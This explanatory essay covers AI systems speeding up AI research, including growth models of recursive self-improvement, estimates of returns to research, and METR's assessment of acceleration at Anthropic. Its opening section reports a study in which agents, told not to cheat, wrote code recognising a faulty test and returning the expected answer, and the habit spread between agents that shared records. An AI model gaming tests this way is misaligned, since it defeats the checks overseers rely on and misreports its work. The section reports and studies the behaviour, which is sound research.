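Sharing experience can spread mistakes and misconduct as well as skill. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any test they couldn't pass honestly. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

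When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass the test, and 34 per cent of those who saw a cheat copied it.

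Vaid also planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid used only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often such habits would start in ordinary use.

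How far a habit spreads seems to depend on how agents pass on their experience. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The notes passed on little of the bad habit, just as they would pass on little of a saxophonist's skill. Training on full records might pass on both, though Vaid says it is not yet known whether a cheat that enters a model's training data does lasting harm.

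A company that pooled all its copies' learning every night could therefore give every copy the same fault by morning. Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after the work has passed hidden tests. Such checks take time, especially when faults show up only weeks later, which limits how often a company could safely merge what its copies have learned.

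## AI that does AI research: how strong the loop must be

What AI systems learn in use could also speed up AI research. The idea of a machine that speeds up AI research goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

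Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in 2001 and 2008. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", and perhaps with inventing it. His version concentrates on the loop in which a process that improves things starts to improve itself, so that each gain also makes it better at finding the next.

People now use the term in conflicting ways, and Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), say this causes a lot of confusion. The loosest sense covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first stone tools. The strictest sense covers only AI that has fully automated its own improvement, but neither sense implies that progress speeds up.

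Good's argument leaves out a premise: for an explosion, machines must get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original machine, the next is 5 per cent better than the first, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet none is more than 22 per cent better than the original. A post by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, objects to Good's word "unquestionably" on these grounds. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in chess, and the post says it is very plausible that machine design works the same way.

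### A model of research

Economists have a standard model of how research produces technology, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let *A* again be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. New algorithms then arrive at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ · *A*^(1 − β).

The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the same team adds a fixed amount each year, so if efficiency doubles in the first year, it grows by only 50 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. To double efficiency every year, the company would have to keep doubling the team.

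Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. Without the extra human researchers, progress would probably have slowed.

Now suppose AI replaces all the human researchers and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. With *c* as a constant, the equation becomes

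d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^(1 + λ − β).

This is the growth equation again, with a loop strength of 1 + λ − β. Progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the return to research,

*r* = λ/β,

exceeds one. Chips and staff don't have to grow, because the improved algorithms supply the extra labour.

The return to research can also be understood as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 1, *A*^β in the model is proportional to cumulative effort, so doubling that effort multiplies *A* by 2^(1/β), or 1/β doublings.

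Better algorithms might make AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) get the same condition for this case, but only by assuming that a gain in ability is worth a proportional gain in numbers, which they call potentially questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, a gain in ability could be worth much more than that.

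### Fizzle and explosion with the same starting point

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the condition with an invented example. A software intelligence explosion is runaway AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone. In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, which makes room for a second AI researcher on the same chips. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and one and a half times as many in the other.

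| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In both cases, ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers doubles each time. Progress slows when the number of papers triples, because the work grows faster than the workforce. When the number of papers rises by half, the workforce grows faster than the work, and in the equation efficiency would reach infinity after eight months. The value of *r* is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so at *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time.

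### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
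| Linear programming (dividing limited resources in the best way) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, where the 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general, about 4, is much rougher. It is the typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year divided by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7 per cent a year.

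These estimates leave out much of the progress in AI. Better tools, instructions and later training improve a model after its first stage of training, and Eth and Davidson think these might double *r*. They think new capabilities, as opposed to doing the same things with less computing power, might double it again. That gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period the data cover, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. Forethought still calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI fully automates AI research and society does nothing to prevent it.

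Later estimates are a little higher but no more certain. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fizzle. Eth and Davidson are among the 22 people who wrote the paper with Chan, so its support for the idea of an explosion is not entirely independent of theirs.

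The estimates could be too high or too low because of how effort was measured. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. If people they didn't count also contributed, and their numbers grew faster, then true effort grew faster than the count and *r* is lower than estimated. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

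### How much progress could fit into a year

Once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run many AI researchers at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test, an AI agent used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

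Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even though each doubling takes longer than the last, the five together fit two and a half years of software progress at today's pace into ten months. But they think, very roughly, that leading AI already gains about as much in a year when growth in computing power is included.

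With *r* = 3, the same five doublings take 73 days, and the equation would allow infinitely many within 81 days. Progress looks the same in both cases for the first month, so we can tell whether it is fizzling or exploding only in later months.

Chan and colleagues calculate more cautiously. They assume no initial surge, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with the recent pace. With the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. The pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take five weeks.

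Most of the gain comes at the end. By this formula, the first 12 months bring only about 17 months' worth of progress at the old pace, which many observers might see as just a good year. The next five months or so bring two years' worth. The curve is continuous, but someone who checked once a year could easily miss the acceleration until it was well under way. The calculation also assumes *r* stays the same and nothing else holds progress back.

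### How close the loop was in 2026

All this applies to full automation. For the partly automated research of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI has to speed up research for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition is

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1,

where *u* is the increase in research productivity that one more ECI point brings. The 6.5 comes from past models. When the efficiency of algorithms rises by a factor of about 2.7, a model gains 6.5 points, so a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points. For *r* they use 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources that go into research both seem to have tripled each year. Here *r* covers spending on experiments as well as researchers, so it isn't quite the quantity that Eth and Davidson estimate.

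With these values, *u* must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive, with the same staff and chips, the loop would be just strong enough.

The value of *u* is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured it directly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. On this estimate, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

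Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, partly because research requires more than labour. But the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. For example, Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at making research decisions. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

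The threshold could also be wrong. It would fall to about 8 per cent if *r* were 2, below the estimate of 9 per cent, and rise to about 31 per cent if *r* were 0.5. So the calculation can't establish whether the loop is strong enough, but it shows which measurements would help most. For instance, a company could give some teams a new model a month before others and compare their results.

### Faster algorithms without broader ability

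The research loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms, so it could sustain itself without much improving the broad capabilities that matter across the economy. For example, an AI might become excellent at making training code run faster, which a computer can check in minutes, but still be bad at running a shop.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms continue to improve them. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency is accelerating, but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, because data for most kinds of work is running short. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so their growth would slow down even as algorithms improved faster and faster.

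Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. This agrees with Reed's argument that AI confined to a data centre lacks the practice it would need for most jobs. But AI that is good only at AI research might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning on the job. Such a discovery could quite suddenly broaden the acceleration to other fields where the data exists.

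Revenue from a better AI system pays for training, data, and chips to run experiments and AI researchers. In the model, the loops that run through this revenue add to the strength of the research loop, which runs through algorithms. If the research loop has 60 per cent of the strength it needs, the revenue loops would have to supply the other 40 per cent. One of the revenue loops doesn't involve better algorithms, since revenue can buy a bigger training run.

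Progress of this kind would be slower than a software intelligence explosion, because companies have to build factories and data centres. It is also easier to obstruct. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects. AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so the strength of these loops depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

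### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips stays the same. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work, and 10 per cent on final training runs. If computing power already limits how many ideas a company can test, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

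In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of labour and experiments, to find out whether the companies can replace experiments with labour, but their paper did not settle the question. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggests that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow that much.

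Suppose a company can run 1,000 useful experiments a year, each 1 per cent as large as its main training run. Better algorithms then make training ten times as efficient, and the company uses the whole gain to train a more capable model. If experiments must grow to 1 per cent of the new scale to stay useful, each takes as many chips as before, and the company can still run only 1,000 a year. If experiments at the old scale are still useful, it can run 10,000 a year on the same chips.

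There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching errors before it starts, stopping it as soon as the answer is clear, and comparing its result with every earlier one. The AI researchers could also work more on harnesses and instructions, which take little computing power to test.

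On the other hand, some of the best ideas work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves results a lot in big training runs but fairly little in small ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore use up the ideas that work at its scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may partly reflect what researchers looked for, since they had good reason to seek ideas that work at large scale while computing power was growing quickly. If it stopped growing, they would look for ideas that work without more of it, as university laboratories with few chips already do.

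### The time it takes to train a model

Adding researchers doesn't shorten a training run that is already under way. Long runs therefore mean a long generation time, and Ord showed that growth can't run away to infinity when the generation time is long.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten training from two months to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. Training runs are long partly because companies choose to make them long. Faster progress would give companies more reason to choose short runs, since a model that takes months to train may be out of date before it is ready. Companies could also keep improving a finished model with better tools and further training, though nobody knows how far that can go.

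A delay would also give more warning. If AI suddenly took over research but each new model still took months to develop, outsiders might see several models arrive before progress became too fast to follow.

### The case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than these estimates suggest. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

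*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the reasons. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short parts of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability should speed it up less than the last. Keeping up the pace also takes exponentially more computing power and money. Finally, Naam saw no sign in September 2026 that progress was accelerating, although METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic in November.

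Naam's estimate implies that the loop has 10 to 20 per cent of the strength it needs, compared with 60 per cent in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Much of that difference could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers today. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the true figure at Anthropic were 1.4 instead of 4, each ECI point would have added only about 2 per cent to productivity, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger. If it were 2, the loop would have to be three to four times stronger.

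An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe also supports Naam. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Further gains also became harder for people to find, but much less so than for the agents. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and can't reach the rest. The result comes from a single run on one task, and a better model might find improvements that these agents couldn't. Still, it suggests that running many more copies of the same AI can't replace a more capable AI.

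*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar argument about the whole process. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that friction will weaken the loop, because more work is wasted or repeated as a company uses more agents and computing power on a problem. The essay also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence.

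Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's record in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In an essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics because AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. He adds that progress often comes from persistence and from combining ideas from neighbouring fields. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks models are less useful because they can't learn as people do, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

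The comparison with mathematics is good evidence that AI can go from poor to excellent quickly, but it is weaker evidence about diminishing returns. A proof doesn't require experiments on thousands of chips, as AI research can. And proving one theorem doesn't make a mathematician better at proving the next, so success in mathematics shows what AI can do in research but not how much the results would speed up later research. Naam's case has the opposite weakness, because it relies on how the loop has worked so far, while AI's usefulness to researchers is changing quickly.

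### The last human tasks

AI will probably take over AI research in stages. Chan and colleagues report that AI at Anthropic completed 26 per cent of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Whether progress rises gradually from there or surges at the end of that transition depends largely on how fast AI does its share of the work.

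Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work at *s* times human speed, and people do the rest. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 1,000 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
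| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, research speeds up fairly gradually as companies automate more of it. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the last 1 per cent of the work takes up nearly all the time when people still do it, and automating it adds more speed than automating everything before it. A company that has automated the other 99 per cent could go from 91 times the old speed to 1,000 times by automating one small task, such as choosing which large experiment to run.

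Even then, the surge may come some time after AI takes over that task, because a sensible company would hand it over as soon as AI did it as well as a person. Suppose AI does 95 per cent of the work at a thousand times human speed and then takes over the last 5 per cent at exactly human speed. Research stays about 20 times as fast as it was without AI. It becomes 39 times as fast once AI does those last tasks at twice human speed, and 168 times as fast at ten times human speed. The surge is therefore only as sudden as AI's improvement on the hardest tasks. It could still be abrupt if those tasks can be split among many copies of the AI, because a company could then assign a million copies at once.

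The feedback loop also becomes strong only when AI does nearly all of the research. Suppose better algorithms make AI proportionally faster, and AI already works ten times as fast as people. If AI does 80 per cent of the research, making it 1 per cent faster speeds up the research by only 0.29 per cent. If it does 95 per cent, the research speeds up by 0.66 per cent. With *r* = 1.4, acceleration sustains itself only if this speedup is above 0.71 per cent, which requires AI to do about 96 per cent of the work. Even then, if people kept doing the other 4 per cent, there would be only another growth spurt.

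In 2023 Davidson's median forecast was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to *The AI explosion might never happen*. If AI's share of AI research rose evenly from 20 to 100 per cent over 2.9 years, AI would take over the last fifth of the work in about nine months. In the right-hand column of the table, research would go from 5 times its original speed to 1,000 times in those nine months, unless a shortage of computing power or the time needed to train each model held it back.

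## Has AI progress sped up, and did feedback cause it?

AI's growing share of the research would lead to a jump only if it changed the pace of progress. Progress seems to have sped up in 2024, when AI could do hardly any research. At least one company seems to have sped up again from late 2025, when AI was starting to do a good deal of the research.

### The change of pace in 2024

Before April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year, and afterwards it rose by about 15, according to Epoch AI. The slower rate depends partly on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40 per cent, but Epoch AI dates that change to October 2024. Another estimate from the time horizon data gives April as the most likely date, with a 50 per cent chance that the change happened between late February and early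 May.

The date matters because the usual explanation for the speedup is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. But if the pace changed in April, some models without long reasoning were already part of the faster trend. Developers may have begun to benefit from reinforcement learning before they used it to teach long reasoning. The comparison also overstates the advantage of reasoning models a little, since developers have put most of their effort into them.

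Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully whether progress had sped up, judging eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. A good fit to past scores is weak evidence of a speed-up, because a flexible curve always fits them at least as well as a straight line does.

| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant pace |
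| A line with at most one bend | At most one change of rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A step, a change of rate or both |
| Four smooth curves, from slightly bent to exponential | Steady acceleration |
| A hyperbola | Acceleration towards infinity at a fixed date |

For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the real scores. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out. For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithm of the values, so a straight line means exponential growth.

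Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted those scores best, though only about a year of the data predates reasoning models.

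Epoch AI also checked whether its ranking of the curves depended on a few scores, by leaving out one model or a tenth of the data at a time. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit about as well as the separate lines. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show whether progress jumped to a new path or curved upwards. All three measures that showed faster progress rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A distortion in the scales could also account for some of the change.

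AI systems doing AI research are very unlikely to have caused the change in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at a few per cent before February 2025. If AI wrote so little code even then, it wasn't speeding up research much a year earlier.

The change may also have been partly temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

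Spending on a new training method can grow very fast while the method is cheap, so progress can speed up for a few years without any feedback loop. Suppose a company spends $99 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning raises the total from $100 million to only $109 million. A second tenfold increase raises it to $199 million, and a third raises it to about $1.1 billion.

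### What the loss curves rule out

If better pretraining had caused the change in 2024, pretraining loss should have started to fall faster that year. Nobody outside the companies could check this until OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, both in response to calls to slow down AI development. The companies measure loss differently, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

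The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while growth in capability scores was speeding up. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Kaplan's article, which oaoage summarises, lists the losses of four later models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
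|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 scored higher. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score rose by 22 points. Even if the lower loss produced all of GPT-4.5's gain, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point at the same rate, so at least 21 of o3's 22 points must have come from something else. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

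These gains came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. They still count as raw capability, but the figures don't show that a feedback loop produced them. People designed the new training, and companies paid for its computing power out of revenue and investment.

Pretraining itself sped up later. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's losses began falling seven times as fast in February 2026, almost two years after the change in the ECI. OpenAI has now trained models with losses below 0.8. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but less than five months at the new rate of 0.156 a year.

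OpenAI's loss had fallen quickly before, however. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, a drop that would take almost four years at the average rate for 2022 to early 2026. The steep drop in 2026 could be another such burst. OpenAI measures this loss on text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code might improve on this measure without improving as much on other text.

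Anthropic's loss curve goes back to Claude 1, from 2023, and includes three models it had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The loss fell sharply with the November model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so its progress that year can't have come mainly from ever larger training runs. Much of it must have come from better methods, but we can't tell from a loss curve whether people or AI found them.

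### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a sudden jump in AI so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. That is about five months of progress at the old rate, slightly more than the earlier estimate of four months from Anthropic's chart.

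Anthropic also reports a slope ratio, the pace after a chosen date divided by the pace before it. If the earlier period ends with Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. But the later period covers only two months and one new model, so its pace is a single gap between models scaled up to an annual rate.

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A reply on the forum LessWrong (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*) points out that Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ operations covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models, so Mythos may have used more. A one-off increase in size would bring forward progress that Anthropic would otherwise have made later. It would also explain why Claude Opus 4.7, released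 nine days after Mythos as part of Anthropic's ordinary line, was only one point above the old trend.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its models had trailed those of other companies on the index, and a company's models improve faster than the world's best while they are closing the gap. Chance could also account for part of the difference. The 90 per cent range for o1-mini on Epoch AI's own index, for example, runs from 133 to 138, almost as wide as the distance between Mythos Preview and the line.

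Feedback is the least supported explanation for Mythos's gains. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the question, because it came too soon to benefit much from any help Mythos gave researchers. Later models are a better test, because they should stay the same distance above the earlier trend if Mythos was a one-time jump and move further above it if progress has sped up.

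According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a single step doesn't explain the progress once the models that Anthropic kept for internal use are included. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Including them raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9. The public models alone could support the single-step explanation, so people who could see only those models had good reason to reach the wrong conclusion.

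### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate of 1.9 comes from the most detailed outside study of an AI company's pace so far. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

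METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier period began about when growth in the ECI sped up, so the acceleration since October 2025 is in addition to most of the 2024 acceleration.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
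| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. A rate of 1.9 times would mean almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year, while 1.1 times would be barely any speedup.

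METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum, which makes the latest gains harder to measure.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

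Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and improving model capabilities. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't verify that finding.

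METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version included details missing from the public wording: its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models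 were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That threshold applies when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

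### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI speeds up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers this from METR's public findings, without having seen the redacted evidence.

Capability depends on both algorithms and computing power. Suppose each had been tripling a company's effective training power every year, for a ninefold increase together. At twice that pace, effective training power would grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still contributes a factor of three, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which used to take three years. So algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's range for this factor is two to three, which allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI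 caused.

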